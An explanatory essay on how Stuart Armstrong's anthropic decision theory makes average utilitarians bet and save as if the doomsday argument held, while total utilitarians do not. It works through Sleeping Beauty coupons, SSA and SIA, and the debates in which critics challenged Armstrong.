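# The doomsday argument in Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory: why average utilitarians seem to expect doom and total utilitarians do not

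## The doomsday argument and two ways of reasoning about one's own existence

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a theory of how to choose when you do not know which of several possible observers you are. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Stuart Armstrong designed it to work without assigning probabilities to being any particular observer. Under ADT, an average utilitarian who knows that she lives early in human history bets and saves as if extinction were more likely than she believes, while a total utilitarian with the same beliefs bets in line with them. In a companion post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), Armstrong calculated the gap between the average utilitarian's beliefs and the odds she acts on. It exactly matches the increase in extinction risk implied by the much older doomsday argument.

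The doomsday argument treats our early place in the order of human births as evidence that few humans will follow us. Some 60 billion people have lived so far. If the species dies out after 200 billion births, someone alive today comes about a third of the way through. If it reaches 200 trillion, she is among the first 0.03 per cent, which looks like a remarkable coincidence.

In "The Doomsday Argument", a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom traces the idea to the physicist Brandon Carter, who did not publish on it, and credits the philosopher John Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in 1993. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it leaves out everything else we know about the threats to our survival. Leslie's version combines that knowledge with birth rank using Bayes'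 theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Bostrom illustrates the step with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls, the other holds a million, and a coin flip decides which urn you draw from. If you draw ball number 7, you should be 99.999% sure that it came from the small urn, because the chance of drawing it was one in ten from that urn and one in a million from the large one. In the doomsday argument, your birth rank replaces the ball number, and two possible totals for humanity replace the urns. Someone who initially gives a 5% probability to a total of 200 billion people and 95% to a total of 200 trillion ends up giving about 98% to the smaller total.

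Leslie never took this to prove that doom is near. According to Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), Leslie still put the chance that we colonise the galaxy at 70%. The argument determines how much to shift the probability of doom, so the final probability depends on the initial one.

In general terms, let p be the probability that humanity survives, as judged before anyone thinks about birth ranks. Let ω be the number of humans who ever live if humanity dies early, and Ω the larger number who ever live if it survives. Our own rank is low enough to turn up in either history. The chance of holding it is 1/ω in the small world and 1/Ω in the large one, and Bayes' theorem gives

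P(survival, given our rank) = (p/Ω) / (p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω).

If p = 1/2 and Ω = 9ω, the probability of survival drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which changes the odds from even to nine to one against. The odds fall by a factor of nine whatever the starting probability, so a person who began at 0.9 would come down to 0.5.

### Is it evidence that you exist at all?

The probabilities 1/ω and 1/Ω need a justification, because nobody drew us from an urn. Bostrom calls the missing premise the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says to reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class (the set of observers you count yourself among), and to leave the prior odds between worlds unchanged. SSA is only a rule for setting certain conditional probabilities. "We don't postulate a time-travelling stochastic stork!" Bostrom writes in *Invalid Objections Against the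 Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of the book, and he does not believe in a literal lottery of souls.

The rule is compelling in simple cases. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* gives the example of a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. She knows the total number of prisoners, but in the doomsday case the total number of people is uncertain, and people no longer agree on the rule.

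Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses a thought experiment from Leslie and Bostrom to show where the two sides disagree. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. A follower of SSA starts at 1/2 because the coin was fair. A low room number was certain on heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance on tails, so she ends up 99% confident of heads. Olum says that before looking at the number, you should already be 99% confident of tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe tails and only ten would be right to believe heads. Seeing the low room number then brings you back to 1/2.

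Olum's starting point is the self-indication assumption (SIA): reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more of them. (Bostrom used the name for the initial boost alone. The definition here is Armstrong's, and it covers both steps.) Applied to human survival, SIA first weights each world by its population:

P(survival, given that you exist) = pΩ / (pΩ + (1 − p)ω).

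With the numbers above, the probability of survival rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is odds of nine to one. Your early rank is nine times less likely in the large world, so taking it into account makes the odds even and returns the probability to 0.5. Ω cancels whatever numbers are chosen, because it multiplies the odds in the first step and divides them in the second. The doomsday argument therefore no longer goes through.

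Dennis Dieks made an early form of this reply in 1992, and by Bostrom's account Kopf and colleagues first showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), Bartha and Hitchcock partly concede Carter and Leslie's point. They grant that, given that we exist, our existing *now* favours an earlier doom, but they argue that our existing at all favours a later one. Both sides accept the arithmetic, and Bostrom sets out the cancellation himself even though he rejects SIA. They disagree about whether your existence is evidence for a later doom.

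Olum supports the point with two thought experiments on which he thinks everyone will agree. In both, a researcher tosses a coin and picks ten people from a very large pool of volunteers if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment she picks them all at random, so being chosen is strong evidence for tails. In the second she has decided to include you however the coin lands, so being chosen is no evidence either way. Olum says that being born is more like the first experiment. In the second, you are guaranteed a place and most of the other participants cannot be, so to liken our own case to it you would have to think that your creation was guaranteed and other people's was not.

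Bostrom answers that you are a sample only from the people who actually exist, because only actual people ever regard themselves as samples of anything. You might learn that some other possible person does not exist, but you could never have learned that about yourself. Olum replies that a volunteer in a numbered room also knows for certain that she was chosen, yet her being chosen still counts as evidence. That seems right as far as it goes, but a volunteer who is not chosen can notice that she wasn't, while a possible person who never exists cannot notice anything. The analogy fails on the very point the two sides disagree about, which is one reason to doubt that more examples of this type will settle it.

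### What each assumption costs

SSA needs a reference class, and the answer depends on which one you pick. In Olum's example, God tosses the coin again, but this time heads produces ten humans, and tails produces the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Although you know you are not a chimpanzee, the probability you give to heads depends on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to belong to your reference class. You should be nearly certain of heads if they are, and give it a probability of 1/2 if they are not.

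The same thing happens with human survival. Leslie expected our distant descendants to be "in evolutionary much modified form", so it is reasonable to ask whether they belong to our reference class. Alternatively, the class might include other intelligent species, who exist whether or not we survive. The answers for p = 1/2 and Ω = 9ω are as follows.

| Reference class | Members if humanity dies early | Members if it survives | Survival under SSA | Survival under SIA |
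|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first ω humans | ω | ω | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All humans | ω | 9ω | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All humans and 7ω other observers | 8ω | 16ω | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The SIA column stays the same because the size of the reference class cancels out, provided the class includes every position you might occupy. The SSA column goes from no doomsday effect to a severe one and then partly back, and enough aliens would bring it almost to 0.5. Olum finds it very strange that observers who can have no contact with us should change our forecast for our own species. Bostrom replies that they change only our beliefs, as evidence about distant things often does, and not the physical chances. This answers the charge of spooky influence, but the choice of reference class is still arbitrary. Bostrom himself lists people with brain damage, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers as possible borderline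 cases, and a forecast of extinction should not depend on whether Neanderthals count. He takes the problem seriously enough to revise SSA later in the book, and he eventually rejects the doomsday argument too.

SIA avoids these problems but has others. Bostrom's best-known objection to it is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the field to two theories of the cosmos, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. Physical considerations give no reason to prefer either theory, and a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and our existence as observers therefore makes it about a trillion times likelier. In the doomsday argument, knowing roughly where we come in the order of human births cancels the boost SIA gives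 to larger populations. Here nothing cancels it, because we have no idea where we come among all the observers in the universe. In the limit, SIA would make one's own existence enough to be certain that the universe is infinite, provided that an infinite universe had a nonzero prior probability.

Olum accepts most of this. He says the philosopher is correct if the two theories were equally credible before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that a theory might deserve less initial credence the larger the universe it posits, perhaps in strict proportion, which would leave the two theories equally credible after counting observers. Without some such penalty, a crank could win any argument by claiming that each planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". However, the penalty has to be limited to cosmology. If it also applied to the number of future humans, it would cancel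 the boost that SIA gave to survival but leave the effect of our early rank in place. The probability of survival would fall back to 0.1, and the doomsday argument would hold again.

### Two ways to value a population

The two assumptions lead to survival probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and each has a serious drawback. Armstrong's approach also considers what the person doing the reasoning cares about, which neither side had been discussing.

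A total utilitarian values a world by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. An average utilitarian values it by that sum divided by the number of people who ever live in it, or, in the wording of *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in that world who has any welfare. The words "ever live" matter here, because people born long after us still go into the divisor. Suppose one person gains £1, and a pound is always worth the same amount of wellbeing:

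- If 10 people ever live, the total rises by £1 and the average by 10 pence.
- If 90 people ever live, the total rises by £1 and the average by about 1.1 pence.

The total utilitarian values the pound equally in both worlds, while the average utilitarian values it nine times as much in the small one. She can do so without thinking the small world is more likely.

Armstrong points out that choosing between SSA and SIA would not settle how someone should act, even once their values are known. Many of these problems involve exact copies of one person, who will all make the same decision. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, so they can take their copies' matching choices into account, while causal decision theorists count only what their own act brings about and ignore those choices. An evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as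 a causal reasoner who uses SIA, so an onlooker could not tell from their behavior which assumption either of them held.

Armstrong therefore doesn't take a side. He uses only the non-anthropic probability of each world, which is its probability before you take into account that you exist in it or your place in it. Both camps accept that this probability is p for human survival. Suppose an early human knows that p is 1/2 and whether she cares about total or average utility, but has no view on whether SSA or SIA is correct. How should she respond if someone offers her a bet?

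## The Sleeping Beauty bet: how values fix the odds

Armstrong works out his answer on a smaller case, the Sleeping Beauty problem, before turning to human survival. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it lands. If it lands heads, the experiment ends there. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

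A follower of SSA says the probability of heads is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. A follower of SIA says 1/3, because Beauty can't tell apart waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails and on Tuesday after tails, and only one of the three follows heads.

Repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle whether SIA or SSA is right, because the result depends on how you score the guesses. Armstrong uses a variant called the incubator, in which a machine creates one Beauty on heads and two on tails, and nobody exists beforehand. If you run it a million times and every copy guesses tails, about two thirds of the copies will be right, which favours SIA. But if you score each run by the share of its copies who guess right, guessing heads does as well as guessing tails, which favours SSA.

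### Two prices for one coupon

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by offering Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it if every pound is worth the same to her?

Suppose first that she is a total utilitarian. On Sunday she can see that a price of £x will cost her x once on heads. On tails she will gain 1 − x twice, because she will get the same offer on both days and make the same choice. The expected gain from buying is

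½[2(1 − x) − x] = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. She should therefore pay up to about 67p. Someone who thought only about the coupon in front of her and believed that tails had a probability of 2/3 would pay the same, so the total utilitarian bets like a follower of SIA. But the probability of tails in her calculation is still 1/2, and the extra weight on tails comes from collecting the winnings twice. The price is the same for an agent Armstrong calls selfless, who cares only about some outside cause (his examples are hugging orphans and drowning kittens) and spends all her winnings on it.

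Now suppose that Beauty averages over her copies. In the incubator, heads produces one person who loses x, and tails produces two people who gain 1 − x each, which is an average gain of 1 − x. The expected value is

½[(1 − x) − x] = ½ − x,

and she pays up to 50p, like a follower of SSA. (This assumes that nobody else goes into her average.) Armstrong also has a version for the single Beauty who wakes twice. She takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it on the spot, and cares only about the pleasant memories she will have a week later. On tails the drug has wiped out one of the two memories, so the second win adds nothing.

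If tails brought nine wakings instead of two, the total utilitarian would pay up to 90p, while the average utilitarian would still pay only up to 50p. These limits match the probabilities of survival in the human case before accounting for birth rank, which were 0.9 under SIA and 0.5 under SSA.

### From Sunday's plan to Monday's choice

Beauty can work out these prices on Sunday, but she has to act on them after she wakes. Armstrong needs principles to connect the two, and the 2017 version of his paper gives three.

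The first, anthropic diachronic consistency, requires an agent's choices to be consistent over time, even if amnesia or copying comes in between. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty wants to buy the coupon at 60p but expects to refuse it when she wakes. She would then pay a little to change her later choice, although her preferences and her knowledge of the coin are the same on both days, and anyone who noticed could make money from her. The principle rules this out, so Beauty does on waking what she wanted on Sunday. In the original experiment, selfless agents and both kinds of utilitarian need no other principle.

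The incubator version has no earlier Beauty to make a decision on Sunday, so it needs a second principle, called irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, agents should not change their decision because of something outside the experiment that doesn't affect their own situation. Adding an earlier Beauty to the story would therefore make no difference, and the copies should do what she would have wanted. Armstrong expected some readers to find the 2011 form of this principle too strong, since whether extra copies matter is part of what people are arguing about. He offered an axiom he considered equivalent, that identical agents who want the same things should choose as if one agent controlled them all. This axiom is easier to accept, but someone who thinks she is responsible only for her own coupon would still reject it.

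Under the third principle, irrelevant inside details, agents should choose the same way in any two problems with the same worlds, probabilities, choices and payoffs. Armstrong needs this principle for selfish agents because the consistency argument does not apply to them. Copies who care only about themselves have different goals, so one might well pay to change another's choice.

### What does a selfish Beauty want?

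Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a selfish Beauty should pay up to 50p for the coupon, just as the averager should. She doesn't care what happens to any other copy, so if she buys the coupon she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, which are the same payoffs as the averager's.

The 2011 paper also reaches the same price indirectly. If the two copies on tails hate each other, so that a gain for one is an equal loss for the other, the coupon is worth nothing to either of them on tails, because both buy or neither does. They therefore won't pay anything for it and behave as if they were certain of heads. Armstrong suggested treating a selfish Beauty as an even mixture of this rival and a selfless agent. The expected gains are −x/2 for the rival and 1 − 3x/2 for the selfless agent, and their average is ½ − x.

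Under Armstrong's post, a commenter, Manfred, objected that the principle connecting selfish agents to averagers was too loose. Suppose a second coin toss splits each outcome in two, giving four equally likely worlds. One heads world has one person and the other is empty, while each tails world has one person. There are still three possible people, and each still loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. But no world has more than one person, so averaging changes nothing and an averager would pay up to 67p. Armstrong replied that an averager necessarily cares who shares her world, and he tightened the principle to compare only problems with the same worlds and the same number of people in each. This rules out the counterexample, but it doesn't show that a selfish agent should value a world with two copies of her the way an averager does.

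In the 2017 version, Armstrong no longer gives all selfish agents the same price. He distinguishes "physically" selfish agents, who bet like followers of SIA, from "psychologically" selfish ones, who bet like followers of SSA. Suppose the incubator makes two bodies on tails and only one of them, picked at random, on heads. A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body, which is certain to exist on tails but has only an even chance of existing on heads. Her expected gain is therefore ½(1 − x) − ¼x, and she pays up to 67p. A psychologically selfish agent counts anyone with her mind as herself, and such a person exists however the coin lands. On tails she expects to be one of the two and counts only one gain, so her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she pays up to 50p.

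This is an improvement, because "I only care about myself" does not tell you how to value a world in which you were never created. But when Armstrong discusses the presumptuous philosopher later in the same paper, he goes back to giving "selfish" agents SSA odds without qualification.

Selfish agents also have trouble keeping to their plans. Wei Dai, another commenter on Armstrong's post, asked what a selfish Beauty in the incubator should do if she learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails, and can buy a ticket for x that pays $1 on *heads*. Before she learns her room, she would gain 1 − x on heads but has only a half chance of having to pay on tails, so she would commit herself to any price up to 67 cents. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she would certainly have to pay on tails, and her limit drops to 50 cents. Armstrong answered that she pays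 the higher price if she keeps her commitment, and that someone may be able to exploit the change if she breaks it. Paying 67 cents is a small doomsday argument, since a low room number makes her bet on the world with fewer people, but she does so only because of a plan she made before she knew her room.

In Dai's second case, a hundred people come in off the street. After a coin toss, 99 of them are told how it landed and one is told the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays $1 on heads should be worth up to 99 cents to you, and Armstrong got that figure by averaging over all hundred people. Dai replied that a selfish person should average only over the people she might be, namely those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, each of them would gain 1 − x on heads and lose x on tails, so it would be worth only 50 cents to her, as if she had learned nothing from the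 announcement. Armstrong's preliminary answer was that she must also take into account how much more likely she is to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. That restores the right price, but it adds a probability of hearing the announcement oneself, which the averaging rule alone did not supply.

### Linked decisions and the definition of ADT

So far the copies have been identical, so their choices have matched automatically. But two people can make the same choice without their choices being linked. Armstrong points out that Beauty and a stranger would both pick up a £20 note from the pavement. If she left it there, the stranger would still pick it up, whereas a copy of her facing the same choice would leave it too.

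In the 2017 version, a linking restricts which combinations of decisions several agents can make, such as "we all buy or none of us does". A linking is self-confirming if agents who assume it and then do what is best for them make it true. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. She then maximises her expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds.

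Identical agents hardly need this machinery. It is meant for agents who differ a little, because they can't simply assume that they will choose alike. In an example from the 2011 paper, two selfless Beauties work for the same cause, but one of them dislikes trading and suffers a loss worth 5p if she buys. Tails produces one of each. Heads produces only one Beauty, who is equally likely to be either kind. Armstrong's calculations give the following expected gains from buying. (The bottom row, which he did not give, uses the same method.)

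| Price | Do they assume a link? | Beauty who doesn't mind trading | Beauty who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | No | −10p | −15p |
| 60p | Yes | +10p | +5p |
| 66p | Yes | +1p | −4p |
| 66p | No | −16p | −21p |

At 60p, each Beauty buys if she assumes their decisions are linked and refuses if she doesn't. If both assume the link, both buy, so the assumption is correct. At 66p, assuming the link would lead one to buy and the other to refuse, which contradicts it. They therefore decide separately, and both refuse. Their choices match, but not because of the link. Above 67p, both would refuse even if they assumed the link, so the assumption is correct again. The link therefore fails only between about 63p and 67p, where the dislike of trading is just enough to change one Beauty's decision.

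The idea of acting for all one's copies at once comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the plan that looks best before she has observed anything and then follows it, rather than revising her probabilities and deciding again after each observation. Beauty does this when she works out her price on Sunday. The 2017 paper presents ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and of a close relative, functional decision theory. In a LessWrong discussion that year, Armstrong agreed that ADT was "nothing but a fragment of UDT applied to anthropic problems" and was not interesting as decision theory. He had presented it separately because people who work on anthropic problems could accept its principles without needing the full case for UDT. He hoped to lead them on to UDT afterwards, but seven philosophy journals rejected the paper. Oxford's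 Future of Humanity Institute eventually published it as a technical report, as he announced in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*.

### Does ADT maximise expected utility?

A critic who debated ADT with Armstrong on LessWrong in 2012 thought that an agent should list the people she might be, multiply the probability of being each one by how well that person does, and add up the results. ADT instead combines the payoffs of everyone in a world into a single number and weights it by the probability of that world. The critic objected that "selfish" and "altruistic" then describe ways of combining payoffs, so an agent who uses the "selfish" rule may not get what a selfish person wants.

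The critic's example has two equally likely worlds, one with a single person in it and the other with two, and the prize for a winning bet is a candy bar. In the first problem, you have a 1/3 chance of being each of the three people. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person who is alone and a 1/4 chance of being each of the others. Someone who wants candy should pay up to 2/3 of a bar for a bet on the two-person world in the first problem and up to 1/2 in the second. Averaging gives 1/2 in both problems and adding gives 2/3, so each rule is right in only one of them.

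Armstrong answered that the problem was underspecified, because the critic had given anthropic probabilities without saying which theory produced them. He said that if they came from SSA, the worlds in the first problem could not be equally likely, and ADT would give the right price once the odds were corrected. The critic pointed out that the example set even odds in both problems. Armstrong then asked what could change the anthropic probabilities without changing anything else. The critic suggested varying how long Beauty stays awake, but Armstrong replied that if this gave her any information about the coin, ADT would use it too.

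Armstrong has the stronger argument here. With even odds in both problems, SIA gives the first set of probabilities and SSA gives the second. The example assumes that there is a fact about which set is correct, but ADT was designed to work without such a fact. The general charge also fails for total and average utilitarians. They care about how the world turns out, regardless of who they are in it, so weighting each world's value by its probability is the same as maximising expected utility.

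The complaint about labels is stronger for selfish agents, whose goals do depend on who they are. Armstrong admitted in the same exchange that they were "a bit more tricky" and that he needed arguments from symmetry or a veil of ignorance to handle them. By 2017 he had two kinds of selfishness with different betting prices, so calling an agent "selfish" had not been enough to determine how it would bet.

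### Where do the outside probabilities come from?

Another objection, raised on LessWrong in 2017, was that far-fetched possibilities will swamp every ordinary decision unless ADT has some way to treat them as unlikely. For example, you might have a copy somewhere in the form of a Boltzmann brain, a brain with your memories that forms by chance out of random matter. ADT could use the probabilities of an imaginary outside observer, but these depend on which universe the observer is outside. The critic saw this approach as a roundabout way to bring back the probabilities that ADT was supposed to avoid.

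Armstrong replied that the outside observer is only a figure of speech. He is willing to assign a probability to the existence of a Boltzmann copy, starting from any reasonable prior over possible universes. He rejects the further question of whether you are the copy, because in his view you are both and your decision controls both. He added that SSA and SIA also need these starting probabilities, which they then adjust. The critic found this clearer but still doubted that someone reasoning from her own evidence could always identify the anthropic step and omit it.

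The point about starting probabilities is a good answer to followers of SSA or SIA, since they use the same prior. But the two Beauties who differ over trading show why the remaining doubt is justified. The one who doesn't mind trading knows which kind she is. An outsider who learned that a Beauty of this kind was awake would raise the probability of tails to 2/3, because tails was certain to produce one and heads had only an even chance. Armstrong keeps it at 1/2, on the grounds that any given Beauty is equally likely to be of this kind in either world. SSA also gives 1/2, while SIA would give 2/3. The choice affects the example too, because with a probability of 2/3, both Beauties would gain by buying at 60p without assuming any link.

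The non-anthropic probability is not always clear when an agent learns something about herself. This problem does not arise for human survival if all she learns about herself is her birth rank. Someone holds any given early rank whether or not humanity dies out soon, so an outsider who heard that the rank was occupied would leave the probability of survival at p.

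## Bets and savings that depend on human survival

In the September 2017 revision of his paper, Armstrong offers an early human two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, and the other pays £1 if event Y happens. X ensures that humanity survives, while Y has nothing to do with survival. Both events have probability p, which is also the probability that humanity survives, so humanity survives exactly when X happens. If p is 1/2, Y could be a coin landing heads.

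A total utilitarian values a pound equally in both histories, so each coupon is worth p to her and she is indifferent between them. An average utilitarian is not. The X coupon pays only if humanity survives, so she always divides the pound by Ω, and the coupon's expected value is

p/Ω.

The Y coupon pays with probability p whether or not humanity survives. When it pays, she divides by Ω with probability p and by ω with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

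p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

The second value is larger because ω is smaller than Ω. With p = 1/2 and Ω = 9ω, the Y coupon is worth five times as much to her as the X coupon, so she would rather have one Y coupon than four X coupons. She still thinks X and Y are equally likely, but she prefers Y because some of its payouts come in the history with fewer people, where a pound raises the average more.

### What an onlooker would infer

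Someone who saw only her choices might conclude that she thought survival unlikely. In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong makes this precise with "revealed probability", the probability an onlooker would infer from an agent's bets, given an assumption about what the agent values.

Suppose the onlooker offers her either £1 for certain or a prize of £r that she gets only if humanity survives, and raises r until she no longer minds which she gets. A total utilitarian who reaches that point at £10 must think that survival has a probability of 1/10. But an average utilitarian values the certain pound at p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω and the prize at rp/Ω. An onlooker who mistakes her for a total utilitarian will work out 1/r from the point where the two are equal, and get

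p′ = (p/Ω) / (p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω).

This is the doomsday argument's formula, under SSA, for the probability of survival given our birth rank. With the usual numbers she demands at least £10, so she seems to give survival a probability of 0.1, though she actually gives it 0.5. If she is 95% confident that 200 trillion people will live rather than 200 billion, she demands at least about £54, as if she were 98% sure of the smaller total.

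The formulas match because both divide by the number of people who ever live, though for different reasons. Under SSA, 1/Ω is the chance that a random member of a surviving humanity would have our birth rank. For the average utilitarian, 1/Ω is how much a pound adds to the average if humanity survives.

Armstrong points out other similarities to the doomsday argument. If the prize depends on a coin toss instead of survival, the average utilitarian asks for £2, just as a total utilitarian would, because the toss is independent of how many people will live. The doomsday argument doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated events either. Her bets also depend on whom she includes in the average, much as SSA's probabilities depend on the reference class. If she also counts 7ω aliens who exist either way, her revealed probability of survival rises from 0.1 to 0.33, the same figure SSA gives when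 the reference class includes those aliens.

### Who gets the offer?

Sleeping Beauty's coupon seems to give different results from a bet on human survival. With the coupon, the average utilitarian bets at even odds and the total utilitarian favours the world with more wakings. With human survival, the total utilitarian bets at even odds and the average utilitarian favours the world with fewer people. This is because Beauty gets an offer every time she wakes, while only early humans get one in the survival bet.

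Armstrong's premises imply the following break-even prices for a £1 coupon on survival, though he does not compare the two cases directly. The prices hold if everyone offered the coupon makes the same choice.

| Who can buy the coupon | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ever lives, without knowing their birth rank | £0.90 | £0.50 |
| A fixed number of early people | £0.50 | £0.10 |

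The prices in the top row are the same as for a Sleeping Beauty who wakes nine times on tails, because there are nine times as many buyers if humanity survives as if it goes extinct.

If only a fixed number of early people can buy the bet at £x, the same number of people gain £(1 − x) each if humanity survives or lose £x each if it goes extinct. The total utilitarian therefore pays up to 50p. The average utilitarian divides the total gain after survival by a population nine times as large as the one after extinction, so she breaks even when (1 − x)/9 = x, at 10p.

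The total utilitarian's prices equal the probabilities of survival under SIA before and after someone learns her birth rank, and the average utilitarian's prices equal those under SSA. Each utilitarian pays less in the bottom row of the table because the people who live late can no longer buy the coupon, not because she has changed her mind about survival.

The bottom row does not depend on linked decisions either. If only one early person gets the offer and nobody else's choice is linked to hers, she pays the same 50p or 10p. The top row does need linked decisions, because without them a buyer who doesn't know her rank would have to estimate how likely she is to be in each world. So the bets that look like the doomsday argument come from average utilitarianism alone, and ADT's contribution is to leave the probability of survival at p.

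### Saving for a future that may not come

Saving is also a bet on survival, with present consumption as the stake. In a 2018 post, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong imagines a disaster in ten years that has a 50% chance of ending humanity. Someone can consume c now or a larger amount s in twenty years. If humanity has died out by then, she loses her savings.

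A total utilitarian waits if s is more than 2c, because she has an even chance of getting nothing. So does someone who cares only about her own consumption. An average utilitarian gets an expected value of ½(c/ω + c/Ω) from consuming now and ½(s/Ω) from waiting, so she waits only if

s > c(1 + Ω/ω).

If Ω = 9ω, s must be more than 10c for an average utilitarian to prefer the later payment. She would therefore choose £100 today over £900 in twenty years. A selfish person would make that choice only if they thought the probability of survival was below 1/9.

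Armstrong had already tried a model with many generations in 2015. Each generation has a probability p of being followed by another, and each new generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q. (He introduces p as the probability of extinction, but his calculations use it as the probability of survival.) He assumes pq is less than 1, which keeps the expected population finite. Each generation can consume a resource or invest it, and if it invests, the next generation (if any) gets r times as much.

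The total utilitarian invests if pr is greater than 1. To the average utilitarian, a pound today is worth C, the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of people who ever live. If humanity reaches the next generation, each possible value of N is q times as large, with the same probability as before, so a pound is then worth C/q. She therefore invests only if pr/q is greater than 1. This amounts to discounting the next generation's consumption by a factor of p/q, compared with p for the total utilitarian.

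Suppose that p = 0.6 and q = 1.5. The total utilitarian invests if the resource will grow by more than 67% in a generation, while the average utilitarian requires growth of more than 150%. An onlooker who mistook the average utilitarian for a total utilitarian would infer that she sees a 40% chance of reaching the next generation. SSA also gives 40% to someone who knows her birth rank, so the match with the doomsday argument holds in this model too. The gap between the two utilitarians widens with time. To be worth keeping for five generations, a resource has to grow about 13-fold for the total utilitarian and 98-fold for the average utilitarian.

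Armstrong thought in 2015 that ADT could make this effect either stronger or weaker. In his example, survival is unlikely at every step, and the population grows at the same rate in every generation except one. Someone in the unusual generation who considered only her own choice would discount by her own generation's growth rate. But if she treats her choice as linked to every other generation's, her generation has little effect on the result unless it comes very early, and she discounts by the usual rate. That makes her more patient if her generation is growing faster than usual, and less patient if it is growing more slowly.

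This works only if a single decision must cover every generation. People who know which generation they are in can follow a plan that specifies a different choice for each one. The average utilitarian can then value each generation's choice separately and add up the results, so the best plan uses each generation's own discount rate, and linking the decisions changes nothing. In the doomsday argument, people know roughly when in history they live, so ADT should neither strengthen nor weaken the effect.

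### How Armstrong's claim changed

In the 2011 version of his paper, Armstrong concluded that the doomsday argument was absent from ADT, at least "until a better version is produced". He reasoned that selfish agents and average utilitarians do not care directly about human extinction, so they would not use bets to prevent it. He could construct something like the argument only for people who were selfish towards their own generation but selfless about the survival of the species. He considered such people odd and was not surprised that they would behave oddly.

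By 2015 Armstrong had found that average utilitarians discount the future more steeply than total utilitarians. He still denied that this was a real doomsday argument, because the difference followed from their values and had nothing to do with anthropic reasoning. In 2017 he described much the same effect as "a very close replication of the doomsday argument" in behaviour and revealed probabilities, but said it was not a genuine one, because the actual risk is no higher and the average utilitarian does not believe that survival has become less likely.

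The 2011 argument was wrong because it addressed only whether an average utilitarian would want to prevent extinction. She can bet as if extinction were likely without caring about it for its own sake, because extinction changes the number of people over whom she averages. By contrast, Armstrong's view of the underlying facts hardly changed between 2015 and 2017. He had already traced the effect to average utilitarian values, and he later found a bet that reproduced the doomsday formula exactly.

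A commenter on the 2018 post objected that this still isn't the doomsday argument. The original argument uses our birth rank to change the probability of doom, and our preference for total or average utility doesn't affect that calculation. Believing that doom is near is therefore different from betting on it to serve some goal, and the commenter concluded that a theory of decisions cannot replace one of probabilities. In another exchange under the post, Armstrong said that ADT can readily produce betting odds, but that problems start when people read those odds as probabilities, because they first have to decide how much they value two copies of themselves getting a reward rather than one.

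The commenter is right about the original argument, and Armstrong himself had said that the average utilitarian's beliefs do not change. Armstrong's reply about copies also doesn't quite fit the survival coupon, since an early human with a known birth rank may have no copies. In her case, an onlooker needs to know how much less a pound is worth to her when more people will live. But his general point holds, because a price of 10p could come from a total utilitarian who gives survival a probability of 0.1 or from an average utilitarian who gives it 0.5.

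### Betting on doom and trying to prevent it

Another commenter asked Armstrong in 2017 whether we must act as if the risk had increased, for example by investing in defences or by starting to party. He answered, "If you're a consistent average utilitarian, yes." His answer is correct for bets and savings, but it doesn't follow that an average utilitarian should put more effort into preventing extinction.

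Suppose that humanity would end painlessly through universal sterility, the kind of doom Armstrong said he had in mind in 2011, and that every life contains the same amount of wellbeing. The average is then the same whether humanity dies early or survives, so an average utilitarian would pay nothing to prevent extinction, even though she bets as if it had a probability of 0.9. The total utilitarian bets at even odds but would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, because survival adds 8ω good lives. The average utilitarian would want humanity to survive if later lives were going to be better than ours, and to end if they were going to be worse.

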